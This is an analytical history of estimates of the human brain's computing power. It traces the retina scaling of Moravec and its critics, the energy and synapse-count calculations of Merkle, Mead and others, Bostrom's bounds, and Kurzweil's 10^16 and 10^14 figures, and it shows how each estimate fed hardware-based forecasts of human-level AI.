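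McCarthy also rejected what he took to be an argument for neural networks based on their presence in animals. He wrote that animal minds evolved, and that evolution cannot produce some possible designs. If a designer can find better methods than evolution did, a machine might match a person with less computing than the brain does, and even a perfect estimate of the brain's computing power would overstate what the machine needs.

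### From the retina to the brain

By the mid-1980s Moravec no longer expected anyone to build a supercomputer for AI, and he decided to present his case more rigorously in a book, *Mind Children*. In it he stopped counting switches and used the functional method, starting from the retina. His 1998 paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* also starts from the retina and gives the calculation in full.

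The human retina has about 100 million neurons of five kinds. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through three kinds of intermediate cell to the ganglion cells, whose million fibres make up the optic nerve. Each fibre reports on one patch of the image, indicating a difference in brightness across space (an edge) or over time (a movement). The retina delivers about ten such reports per second for each patch. Programs for robot vision did a similar job, and needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement:

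1,000,000 image points × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The figure of 100 instructions came from experience with working programs and was close to what Moravec had used before. In 1976 a PDP-10 had needed 160 seconds for a million points, or about 160 instructions per point. His retina figure was the same in 1988 and 1998, so the tenfold increase in his estimate for the whole brain came entirely from how he scaled that figure up.

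In 1988 he scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13 operations per second. *The Universal Robot* (1991) compares this to the fastest computers of the time. One Cray 2 supercomputer could do the work of a retina, and ten thousand could do the work of a brain. In 1998 he scaled by volume instead, putting the brain's 1,500 cubic centimetres at about 100,000 times the size of the retina, and got 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

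| Basis for scaling | Brain divided by retina | Instructions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron counts given in 1998 (100 billion and 100 million) | 1,000 | 10^12 |
| Ratio implied by the 1988 estimate | 10,000 | 10^13 |
| Volume, as used in 1998 | 100,000 | 10^14 |

The 1988 result is hard to reconstruct from Moravec's later account. He said he had scaled by neuron count, but the counts in his 1998 paper give a ratio of 1,000, which would have put the brain at 10^12. He must have used a ratio of about 10,000.

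Moravec switched to scaling by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. His estimate of 1,000 MIPS for the retina's 100 million neurons works out to 10 instructions per second for each neuron, while his volume-based estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain's 100 billion neurons works out to an average of 1,000. Moravec said that even this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed impulses per second. He meant the estimate for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

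The ratio of 100,000 is approximate. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so its volume is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres and the brain is at least 30,000 times larger. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he gave its dimensions as two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick, which makes the ratio about 50,000 if the retina is round. He called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

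Moravec's readers introduced further uncertainty. In the online discussion *Building a brain, revisited* (1990), John Nagle cited *Mind Children* for a figure of 10^14 bits per second and counted 64 bits as one FLOP, as Freitas later did. That gives about 1.6×10^12 FLOP/s, roughly a sixth of the 10^13 arithmetic operations per second that Moravec gave a year later. Ralph Merkle, who made his own version of the retina calculation, used a range of ratios instead of a single one.

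### Is the retina typical?

The journal that carried the 1998 paper also published comments on it and Moravec's replies. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the Future of Humanity Institute's roadmap, doubted that anyone could estimate the brain's computing power from the retina. He argued that evolution has highly optimised the retina, which has to be flat to do its job, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network and might compute much more.

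Sandberg also thought volume was a bad basis for comparison because the tissues differ in structure. He preferred neuron counts, and estimated that the brain had 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be "one or two orders of magnitude too small", but his smaller ratio implies that it was too large, since it would reduce 100 million MIPS to between 1 million and 10 million.

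His other calculation gives 10^16 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's estimate. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of roughly 100 neurons each and assumed that each column connects to 1% of the others, which makes 10^14 links. Each link carries 100 impulses per second, and each impulse counts as one instruction. A rate of 100 impulses per second is high for one neuron, but a column of 100 neurons would reach it if each fired once per second.

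Moravec replied that volume was a far better guide to computing power than neuron count. Two small neurons use as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to maximize computation per unit of volume, whatever the number of cells. He admitted that the retina might be unusual, but said that the error could be in either direction. Because vision is so important and the retina has to be thin, evolution may have packed more computation into it than into other tissue, which would make his estimate for the brain too high. But the retina also has to be transparent, and evolution may have found better designs for the rest of the brain, where that isn't necessary, which would make his estimate too low.

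Moravec also rejected Sandberg's count of impulses, arguing that it is "the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". He had changed his mind since the 1970s, when he based his own estimates partly on how often neurons can switch.

Another critic, Paul Hughes, asked why Moravec ignored microtubules, and suggested that they might raise the estimate by at least two orders of magnitude. Moravec replied that his functional method started from what the whole retina does, so if microtubules help to detect edges and movement, the 1,000 MIPS already include their contribution. This answer works for the retina, but for the rest of the brain it depends on the assumption that Sandberg had questioned. Moravec restated that assumption in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), writing that most of the brain remains mysterious, but its neurons seem to work about as hard as those in the visual system.

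### The Deep Blue and memory checks

Moravec looked for independent support in chess. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining 200 million positions per second. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to keep up. (Most of Deep Blue's speed came from special chess chips. For any other purpose, according to *Power and Presence* (1998), a chapter summary from his book *Robot*, it could do only about 1,000 MIPS.)

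Three million MIPS is about a thirtieth of 100 million. Moravec argued that chess is a strange task for a human brain, and that Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to it at one-thirtieth efficiency. He concluded that the match supported his estimate.

The support is weak, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain's figure were 10^13, as Moravec had thought in 1988, the same reasoning would give an efficiency of about a third, and at Sandberg's 10^16 it would be about one three-thousandth. The match rules out neither value. Kasparov also didn't play by examining millions of positions, so the computing power Deep Blue needed for its method is weak evidence of how much he used.

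For his other check, Moravec supposed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, which Sandberg agreed fitted the experience of people who build neural models. That makes 100 million megabytes. Computers had long had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, so a brain with that much memory should run at about 100 million MIPS. But this ratio reflects what computer buyers want, because a machine with too little memory can only run small programs and one with too much takes unpleasantly long to work through it. Moravec thought the ratio suited anything that operates at a human pace, and he named exceptions, such as security cameras that store a lot and process it slowly. The check shows that his figures for speed and memory are compatible, but it would not have exposed a tenfold error in either.

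### When the hardware would arrive

Moravec used each estimate to predict when computers would be powerful enough. The price he had in mind changed along with the estimate.

| Year | Estimate | Hardware he expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 operations/s | A million linked chips in about ten years, for a few billion dollars |
| 1976 | A million PDP-10s | A $1 million system in about ten years |
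| 1978 | A million PDP-10s | A $10 million computer by the 21st century |
| 1988 | 10^13 operations/s | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 instructions/s | A $1,000 computer in the 2020s |

The 1976 forecast depended on an unusually fast fall in prices. A small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10 cost about $1,000, so a million of them would have cost $1 billion. Moravec expected mass-produced microprocessors to cut the cost of computing by a factor of 100 in five years and by another factor of 10 in the next five, which would reduce the total to $1 million. In the popular version of 1978, he assumed that costs would fall by only a factor of 10 every five years.

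Between 1988 and 1998 Moravec made the target a hundred times harder by asking for ten times the computing power at a tenth of the price. The expected date hardly moved, because he now believed computers were improving faster. He had plotted the speed that $1,000 could buy, using data on 150 machines built since 1900. Performance had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. A personal computer of 1997 ran at just over 100 MIPS, so reaching 100 million MIPS required about a millionfold improvement, or 20 doublings. That would take until 2017 at one doubling per year, or 2027 at one every 18 months. Moravec wrote that home computers would reach the target "before 2030".

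The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of Moravec's estimate, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he didn't think anyone would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what a person could do. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, and he suggested a price of $1,000 for the "brain".

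To defend his forecast, Moravec also had to answer people who pointed out that AI had made little progress in forty years. He replied that the computers available to AI researchers had stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 because, although computing became much cheaper, the money available for each machine fell just as quickly. After 1990 the speed of their machines began to double every year, and robots started to drive across country and computers started to recognise speech.

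The economist Robin Hanson questioned this account in the published comments. He asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best computer any researcher had. If it was the typical one, a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec tested this in a simple model with 1,000 researchers, where computing power per dollar doubles every year and the hardware for human-level AI arrives in year 20. Firing half of them and spending the savings on computers brings it forward to year 19. Keeping only ten brings it forward to year 14, but he thought ten people could not do enough trial and error in that time. Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without the number of trials needed and the cost of each. By bringing in trial and error, Moravec had accepted that hardware was not the only limit, though he still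 believed it set the pace under the conditions of the time.

Hanson also noticed that Moravec's examples of progress, such as chess, speech and image analysis, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they considered them limited by computer speed. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by the amount of knowledge in a program, where faster computers might not help much. Moravec answered that human intelligence is mostly unconscious and needs both enormous speed and enormous knowledge. When Hanson pressed him on whether the knowledge would arrive as quickly as the hardware, Moravec said he expected it to come from a commercial robot industry.

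Wlodzislaw Duch, a computer scientist, made the more general point that speed is only one necessary condition for intelligence. In reply, Moravec asked whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only about a thousand times smaller than a person's, whereas he estimated that AI researchers had been working with computers a hundred million times too weak.

Moravec later pushed the date back without changing the estimate. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, quotes him as saying in 2009 that home computers had reached about 10,000 MIPS, that costs had fallen more slowly since 1990, and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. Grace knew of no evidence for the slowdown and found that recent hardware prices were in line with Moravec's earlier forecast.

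## Estimates from nanotechnology, chip design and transhumanism, 1989 to 1998

While Moravec was revising his figure, other people began to estimate the brain's computing power for different reasons. Some hoped to build computers out of molecules and wanted something familiar to compare them with, since they would be far faster than any existing machine. Chip designers noticed that the brain seemed to do much more work per joule than a computer and needed a processing rate to calculate how much more. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans, hoped to copy minds into computers. They called this uploading and wanted to know how big a computer it would take.

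These groups overlapped, and much of their discussion took place outside academic journals. The Foresight Institute promoted molecular nanotechnology, building machines atom by atom, and published a newsletter called *Foresight Update*. According to the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), it dates from 1987. Nanotechnology enthusiasts also met on Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web. Ralph Merkle, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, posted *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* to the group sci.nanotech in June 1989, and the newsletter printed it in August.

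In 1993 and 1994 the transhumanist magazine *Extropy* ran articles by Merkle, Moravec, Drexler and Hanson, which John Filiss cites in his critical essay *Uploading*. Readers of the related Extropians mailing list exchanged estimates of the brain's computing power.

### Merkle's three routes

Merkle (1989) thought neither MIPS nor FLOP/s suited the brain. He proposed counting synaptic operations or adding up the distance all the brain's nerve impulses travel in a second. He then made three estimates.

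For the simplest, he multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second and got 10^16 synaptic operations per second.

For another he used the retina, as Moravec had. He assumed that each of the million fibres in the optic nerve carries the result of about 100 additions, repeated 100 times per second:

1,000,000 fibres × 100 additions × 100 times per second = 10^10 additions per second

The retina has about 10^8 nerve cells, and the textbook Merkle used gave the brain between 10^10 and 10^12. Scaling up his estimate of the retina's computing rate by 100 to 10,000 gives 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second for the brain. Merkle noted that this agreed well with Moravec's figure at the time, 10^13. Merkle's estimate for the retina was ten times Moravec's, because he assumed 100 results per second instead of 10, but the middle of his range for the scaling factor was a tenth of Moravec's factor.

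His third estimate started from energy. Many axons have a fatty covering called myelin, with a bare gap about every millimetre, and an impulse jumps from one gap to the next. The membrane stores electric charge as a capacitor does. Each passing impulse discharges it, and the cell has to spend energy to charge it again. Merkle calculated that cost for one gap and the covered stretch beside it:

Bare gap: 3×10^-13 farads

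Covered stretch: twice as much, 6×10^-13 farads

Energy: ½ × 9×10^-13 farads × (0.11 volts)² = about 5×10^-15 joules per millimetre

He estimated that the brain uses 25 watts and rounded this down to 10, since some of the energy must go to things other than computing. Dividing 10 watts by 5×10^-15 joules per millimetre gives 2×10^15 millimetres of impulse travel per second.

Von Neumann had used the brain's power consumption and a guessed firing rate to calculate the energy of one firing. Merkle instead started with the energy of an impulse and calculated how many impulses the brain could power. His bound is much tighter than the one from Landauer's principle because he used the energy a nerve fibre consumes, not the minimum that physics allows. He expected the bound to be somewhat too high, but by no more than a factor of ten.

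### Is one millimetre worth one synapse?

To compare this distance with his other results, Merkle needed to know how far an impulse travels for each synapse it reaches. Neuroscience textbooks didn't usually give this figure, so he inferred it from the speed of vision. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. Each synapse delays the signal by about one millisecond, so the signal can cross at most 100 synapses in that time. Merkle supposed that it also travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little further. This gives one synapse per millimetre, so 2×10^15 millimetres per second becomes 2×10^15 synaptic operations per second.

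One weakness is that 100 synapses is a maximum, because signals also need time to travel along axons and to bring each neuron to its threshold. If the signal crosses only 10 synapses, they are 10 millimetres apart and the estimate drops to 2×10^14.

A more serious weakness is that Merkle's calculation does not account for the branching of axons. An impulse spreads down every branch and can reach thousands of synapses, and the cell uses energy along the full length of each branch. The calculation should therefore use the total length of axon in the brain divided by the total number of synapses. Merkle instead estimated how many synapses a signal crosses one after another along a single route.

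Merkle's own count of 10^15 synapses shows how large the error is. At one millimetre of axon per synapse, the brain would contain a billion kilometres of axon. If the axons were a thousandth of a millimetre thick, they would take up nearly 800 litres, but a human brain has a volume of about 1.5 litres. Even if axons of that thickness filled the whole brain, each millimetre would need about 500 synapses. Merkle's energy supply would then support about 10^18 synaptic operations per second, rather than 2×10^15.

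Other uses of energy lower the estimate. Merkle acknowledged that axons without myelin use more energy, and many of the fine axons in the brain's grey matter have none. By his method, a bare axon 0.0003 millimetres thick would use about 6×10^-14 joules per millimetre, roughly ten times his figure. He also left out the energy that synapses themselves use. So although his energy estimate came within a factor of five of his estimate from counting synapses, the match is weak evidence for either. His result in millimetres is firmer because it doesn't depend on the spacing of synapses.

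Merkle concluded that the brain's "raw" computing power was between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second. The lower figure is the middle of the range he estimated from the retina, which began at 10^12.

He wanted the figure to describe what nanotechnology could do. He expected that a desktop computer built with mature nanotechnology would perform 10^25 gate operations per second and, with the right software, have the abilities of a billion to a trillion people. Those numbers are 10^25 divided by 10^16 and by 10^13. But a gate operation is a single logical step, such as an "and", and even one addition takes many of them. If each brain operation took 10,000 gate operations, the same computer would match 100,000 to 100 million people.

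### Mead's comparison of energy costs

The ratio of 10,000 comes from Carver Mead, a chip designer at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990) he estimated that a digital chip switches about 10,000 transistors to perform one operation. Mead wanted to persuade engineers that they were building computers inefficiently, and he used an estimate of the brain's processing rate to show how inefficient those computers were. He had no interest in predicting when computers would match the brain.

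A typical microprocessor of 1990 performed 10 million operations per second on about one watt, or 10^-7 joules per operation. Mead credited the brain with 10^16 "complex operations" per second on a few watts, or about 10^-16 joules each, which made it a billion times more efficient than the chip. He expected chips to improve by another factor of 100 before they reached physical limits. Even then, a digital system would need 10 megawatts to match one brain's rate.

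Mead made a slip in calculating the brain's rate. His paper puts the number of synapses at about 10^16, with a nerve pulse arriving at each about ten times per second, which gives 10^17 operations per second, not 10^16. The rest of his argument depends on the lower figure, because 10 megawatts divided by 10^-9 joules per operation is 10^16 operations per second. His result is therefore consistent with 10^15 synapses, the number Merkle used.

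The 10-megawatt figure also excludes the power used outside the processor chips. Mead wrote that a complete computer uses 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as its processor chip alone. By that ratio, the whole system would need between one and ten gigawatts.

Mead traced the waste to two causes. Chips used about 99% of their energy to charge the wires between transistors, and they used each transistor only as a switch, so a multiplication required thousands of them. He argued that nerve tissue uses the physics of its parts directly, for example by letting currents add up where they meet. He called electronic systems that work this way "neuromorphic", and described a silicon retina that his colleague Misha Mahowald had built on the same principle.

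If the brain has 10^14 synapses that each receive one impulse per second, both reasonable values today, it performs 10^14 synaptic operations per second. Its advantage over a 1990 chip then shrinks from a factor of a billion to a factor of 10 million.

Mead's forecast for computers has also aged. Stanford University's *Our Technology*, a web page about neuromorphic chips, credits him with correctly predicting that present-day computers would use ten million times as much energy per instruction as the brain uses per synaptic event. El Capitan now does better than that. It draws about 30 megawatts, or roughly 1.7×10^-11 joules per FLOP, which is about 170,000 times Mead's figure for the brain. (Mead's ratio was for instructions, not FLOPs, so the comparison is rough.)

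In his 1997 doctoral thesis at Caltech, Rahul Sarpeshkar extrapolated from an electronic cochlea to the brain. He argued that analog circuits need fewer resources than digital ones when low precision is enough. Mead had counted each impulse at a synapse as one complex operation, without saying how much arithmetic a digital computer would need to reproduce it. Sarpeshkar later counted 40 FLOPs per impulse, which would make Mead's 10^16 operations per second equal to 4×10^17 FLOP/s.

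Sejnowski and Churchland (1993), in *Computation in the Age of Neuroscience*, made a similar comparison for the honeybee, estimating that its brain performs about 10 teraflops, which they converted in brackets to a thousand gigaflops. Ten teraflops is ten thousand gigaflops, so one of the two figures is wrong by a factor of ten. A bee has just under a million neurons. If a human neuron performs as many operations per second as a bee's, the larger figure implies about 10^18 FLOP/s for a human brain and the smaller one about 10^17.

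### One multiplication with different inputs

By the mid-1990s many people in these circles had done the multiplication themselves. Robert Freitas published his version in 1996 in *Analog*, a science fiction and popular science magazine. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap gives his inputs as 10^10 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing 10 times per second, which makes 10^14 impulses per second, each counted as one bit.

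Freitas then divided by 64 to get about 1.6×10^12 FLOP/s. That is how many 64-bit numbers per second would carry the brain's impulses, but a computer must also process each impulse. Adding just one synaptic weight per impulse would take 10^14 FLOP/s, 64 times as much. The choice of figure greatly affected forecasts. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5×10^12 operations per second, so by Freitas's figure computers had already roughly matched the brain.

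In *Gradual Uploading* (1996), Algimantas Malickas announced to the Extropians list a paper on a slower kind of uploading, in which a computer connected to a living brain gradually learns to imitate it. The roadmap gives his estimate as 10^15 to 10^18 synaptic operations per second, based on 10^11 neurons with 100 to 10,000 synapses each, active 100 to 1,000 times per second.

Five months later, in *Uploading terms* (1997), Malickas widened the range to between 10^13 and 10^18 synaptic events per second, without explaining why he lowered the minimum. He assumed that each event required 10 to 1,000 floating point operations, which gave 10^14 to 10^21 FLOP/s. He had calculated from prices that computing power grew by a factor of 1.64 per year between 1981 and 1995. Although his estimates differed by a factor of ten million, that growth rate meant the most powerful computer would match the brain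 between 2005 and 2039.

Leitl (1997), in *UPLOAD*, another message to the list, played devil's advocate and arrived at 10^20 operations per second. He assumed 10^15 synapses, each updated every millisecond whether or not an impulse had arrived, with 100 operations per update. An ordinary computer would have taken about 32,000 years to simulate one second. Leitl also calculated that storing a brain's connections on the densest memory chips then in laboratories would require hardware that weighed 50 tons and drew 100 megawatts. Nanotechnology might shrink the hardware, but he considered the technology's arrival "uncertain at best" and ended by hinting at cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later.

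Estimating the brain's computing power had become something of a pastime. In *Brain on the Back of an Envelope* (1997), Steve Witham recalled predicting in the late 1970s that computers would simulate a brain in real time by about 2025. Another reader had made the same calculation and reached the same result. Witham tried again with 10^13 synapses, each needing 100 calculations per second, and got 10^15 operations per second. A workstation had about a millionth of the speed and memory required. He expected memory to reach the required level in about 20 years and speed in 60.

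In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines much smarter than people would probably exist within the first third of the 21st century. He used higher inputs than Witham, assuming 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at each synapse and "say, 5 bits" per signal. The product is 2.5×10^17, which he gave as 10^17 operations per second.

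| Estimate | Synapses | Events per synapse per second | Counted for each event | Result per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 operation | 10^16 |
| Mead, 1990 (corrected) | 10^15 | 10 | 1 operation | 10^16 |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10^13 | 10 | 1 bit, then 64 bits to a FLOP | 1.6×10^12 |
| Malickas, 1996, low | 10^13 | 100 | 1 operation | 10^15 |
| Malickas, 1996, high | 10^15 | 1,000 | 1 operation | 10^18 |
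| Leitl, 1997 | 10^15 | 1,000 | 100 operations | 10^20 |
| Witham, 1997 | 10^13 | 100 | 1 operation | 10^15 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5×10^14 | 100 | 5 bits, each one operation | 2.5×10^17 |

Merkle and Freitas used the same firing rate, so the hundredfold difference between their estimates, before the division by 64, came entirely from the number of synapses. Bostrom assumed half as many synapses as Merkle, but ten times the firing rate and five units for each signal, which made his result 25 times Merkle's. Leitl's figure was 100 times Malickas's maximum only because Leitl counted 100 operations for each update.

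No estimate in the table used a firing rate below 10 impulses per second. At one impulse per second, the top of Carlsmith's range for firing rates, and one operation per impulse at each synapse, these synapse counts would give between 10^13 and 10^15 operations per second. The firing rate therefore accounts for much of the gap between the higher estimates here and 10^15 FLOP/s, the middle of Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17.

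### Bostrom's upper and lower bounds

Bostrom thought the true value could not be much higher than 10^17 but might be much lower, because the brain seems to be highly redundant. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the background noise. If 100 neurons fire to send one message, a count of impulses includes the message 100 times, but a computer might need to process it only once.

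Redundancy explains why the figure could be too high, but it doesn't show that a synapse needs only five operations per signal. Bostrom knew that a detailed model of one neuron could use any amount of computing, but he assumed that most of the detail was unnecessary and that simple standard units could replace real neurons. The high firing rate he used also left room for error. At one impulse per second, his other inputs give 2.5×10^15 operations per second, so a synapse could need 100 times as much computation as he allowed before the total passed his upper bound.

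In a note, Bostrom considered the objection that whether a neuron fires can depend on the exact timing of its inputs, so a simulation might need steps of one millisecond instead of ten, which would require ten times as many operations. He left his figure unchanged because he thought the other numbers he had used were too high. He added that a tenfold increase would delay the hardware by only three to five years.

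He used Moravec's 10^14, the figure scaled up from the retina, as a lower bound. He expected the cortex to be more redundant than the retina, since finding edges is a simpler task than thinking and evolution has probably optimised it more. From the same premise, Sandberg had concluded that Moravec's method might underrate the cortex.

Bostrom's argument better supports the claim that 10^14 is enough computing than the claim that it is the minimum. If the cortex wastes more of its activity than the retina does, scaling up from the retina gives too high a figure, and the brain could need less than 10^14.

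Using that little computing power would also require the efficient programs Moravec imagined for thousand-neuron groups, and nobody knew how to write them. Bostrom suspected that people might learn how only by first simulating a whole brain neuron by neuron. In that case, the first machine with human-level intelligence would need computing power closer to the upper bound, and later machines could use less.

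He turned both bounds into dates by assuming that the speed of the best supercomputer would double every 12 or 18 months:

| Target | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 operations/s | 2004 | 2008 |
| 10^17 operations/s | 2015 | 2024 |

The later dates fit the unrounded figure of 2.5×10^17, since extrapolating from 1.5×10^12 in December 1997 to exactly 10^17 would have given about 2014 and 2022. Bostrom thought the trend had little predictive value after about 2012, and the later dates fall beyond that point. Supercomputers passed 10^14 FLOP/s in 2005 and 10^17 in 2018, both within his ranges.

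Bostrom judged that memory would not be the bottleneck. He used the same ratio as Moravec, one byte of memory for each operation per second, and thought a synapse probably stored about one byte while handling 100 signals per second. A computer fast enough to match the brain would therefore have far more memory than it needed. This conclusion depends on the firing rate as much as his main estimate does. At one signal per second, a synapse needs only five operations per second by his count. If it also needs more than five bytes of storage, as in Witham's and Leitl's calculations, memory becomes the bottleneck.

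## Ray Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 calculations per second, 1999 to 2024

Ray Kurzweil probably did more than anyone else to make an estimate of the brain's computing power familiar to the public. People associate him with 10^16 calculations per second, a number he roughly reached in two quite different ways, in the 1990s and in 2005. He later lowered his estimate to 10^14, but from 1999 onwards he kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI.

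### The multiplication of the 1990s

The figure is older than the book that made it famous. In a column for *Library Journal*, Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, multiplied three round numbers:

10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2×10^16 calculations per second

He used the same inputs in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). A thousand connections per neuron is at the low end of today's estimates, which lowers the result, while 200 per second is close to the fastest rate at which a neuron can fire, which raises it.

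The 1992 column compared the brain with the Ricoh RN100, a special-purpose computer that processed 128 million neural connections per second, making it about 150 million times slower than the brain. Kurzweil reasoned that the number of computing elements and the speed of each would both double every 18 months, so total power would quadruple. At that rate, computers would match the brain in about 20 years, by 2012. If total power only doubled every 18 months, it would take until about 2033.

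By 1999 Kurzweil had moved his date for computers matching the brain to about 2020, but he had not changed his figure for the brain. In Edge's interview *The Singularity*, he expected that in about twenty years $1,000 would buy the brain's "20 million billion calculations per second."

### The estimates of 2005

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil switched to the functional method. He cited Moravec's estimate of 10^14, based on the retina, along with estimates based on two other parts of the brain.

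Kurzweil based one estimate on the work of Lloyd Watts, who wrote software that performs the functions of parts of the human auditory system. Watts estimated that a computer needs 10^11 calculations per second to locate sounds as well as a person can, which involves measuring the tiny difference between a sound's arrival times at the two ears. Kurzweil put the brain regions responsible at "at least 0.1 percent" of the brain's neurons and multiplied by 1,000, which gave 10^14 for the whole brain. If those regions hold more than 0.1% of the neurons, the multiplier should be smaller. At 1%, for example, it would be 100, and the estimate would drop to 10^13.

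The other came from a University of Texas simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The simulation represented 10^4 neurons and needed about 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 per neuron. Multiplying by 10^11 neurons gave 10^15 for the brain. But most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny cells with only a few inputs, while a typical neuron in the cortex has thousands, so the per-neuron figure may not apply to the cortex.

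Kurzweil argued that the similar results supported each other, but they provide only weak support because they all assume that the rest of the brain computes about as intensively as the sampled region. Sandberg had questioned the same assumption in Moravec's estimate. Kurzweil then adopted 10^16, which was 10 to 100 times higher than his results, because reverse engineering of the brain was still at an early stage. He called this choice conservative, meaning that a higher target made his forecasts harder to meet.

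In the same book, Kurzweil used the old synapse count again to estimate the computing power needed to copy a particular person's mind, which he thought might require simulating individual neurons and their parts. He assumed 10^14 connections, each able to reset in five milliseconds, and got about 10^16 synaptic events per second. In 1999 he had treated the same count of events as the brain's whole computing power. Now he assumed that each event would need about 1,000 calculations to capture the complex interactions in the dendrites, which brought the total to 10^19 calculations per second.

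### Back down to 10^14

Kurzweil (2012), in *How to Create a Mind*, tried again with a theory of the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain. He proposed that it consists of about 300 million "pattern recognizers", some of which detect simple shapes and others abstract qualities such as irony. In an interview with Fortune (2013) he described each as a module of roughly 100 neurons and said that they all run the same algorithm, an idea he acknowledged was contrary to much of neuroscience. The calculation was:

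3,000 calculations per cycle × 100 cycles per second × 300 million recognizers = 9×10^13 calculations per second

He rounded this to 10^14. The 3,000 came from his experience with hierarchical hidden Markov models, a statistical technique that he considered very similar to what the neocortex does. He thought 3,000 was generous, since most simulations needed less. But the estimate depends on the assumption that the cortex works like this software. It also implies 30 billion neurons in the neocortex, about twice the usual estimate, and leaves out the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons.

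His memory estimate also fell. In 2005 he allowed 10^13 bits, enough for ten million "chunks" of knowledge at a million bits each. In 2012 he allowed 72 bytes for each recognizer, mostly to record which others it connects to, and got about 20 billion bytes, roughly a sixtieth of the earlier figure.

In "About the Author", a question-and-answer piece on the website for *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil described his 2005 estimate as about 10^14, with a range up to 10^16 "to be conservative". He left out the 10^15 he had obtained from the cerebellum. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) uses 10^14. The change since 2005 did not require a new measurement of the brain, because 10^14 was already the bottom of his 2005 range and the result of his 2012 calculation.

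Kurzweil was less exact in speech. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, he said that matching human abilities would take "about a trillion calculations per second", or 10^12. He had just been talking about calculations per second per dollar, so he may have meant a trillion per dollar, in which case $1,000 would buy 10^15 calculations per second.

### Kurzweil on von Neumann

Kurzweil wrote the foreword to the 2012 edition of von Neumann's *The Computer and the Brain* and discussed the book at length in *How to Create a Mind*. He praised von Neumann's book as the first serious study of the brain by a mathematician and computer scientist, but rejected its estimate of about 10^20 bits for human memory. He argued that people remember only a small fraction of what they experience, and that they store it as high-level patterns rather than raw impressions.

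He also thought that von Neumann's figure of 14 inputs per neuron per second was too low by a factor of at least 1,000. Correcting that alone would raise von Neumann's rate for the whole brain to at least 1.4×10^14 bits per second.

Kurzweil credited von Neumann with the insight that a computer and a brain are essentially equivalent, because a digital machine can imitate analog processes as precisely as necessary and its speed can make up for having fewer parts working at once. Von Neumann had been more cautious about whether speed could make up for fewer parts.

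### How the brain figure produces a date

Kurzweil's forecasts rely on a chart of how much computing a fixed sum of money buys. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The brain figure is a horizontal line, and the predicted date is where the two lines cross.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, gives a formula that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines:

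calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)

The exponent for 2023 is just over 16, so by the appendix's figures $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain that year. In the main text, Kurzweil took a date of 2025 from the chart but moved it to around 2020, arguing that specialised chips could make repetitive calculations a thousand times cheaper and that people could use the idle capacity of other computers on the internet.

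A hundredfold change in the brain figure is 6.6 doublings, because 2^6.6 is about 100. The number of years this takes depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Shift in date for a hundredfold change |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 6.6 years |
| 16 months | 8.9 years |
| 18 months | 10 years |
| 24 months | 13.3 years |

The appendix's formula has a doubling time of about 11 months around 2023, and it puts the crossing in 2016 for a brain figure of 10^14 and in 2028 for 10^18. Kurzweil could therefore say that his forecast did not depend on a precise estimate. He reckoned that a brain figure a thousand times too low would delay the Singularity by only about eight years, and one a million times too low by about fifteen.

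Prices fell more slowly than the formula predicted. Kurzweil reported in *The Singularity is Nearer* that a dollar in 2023 bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after adjusting for inflation. That is one doubling every 16 months.

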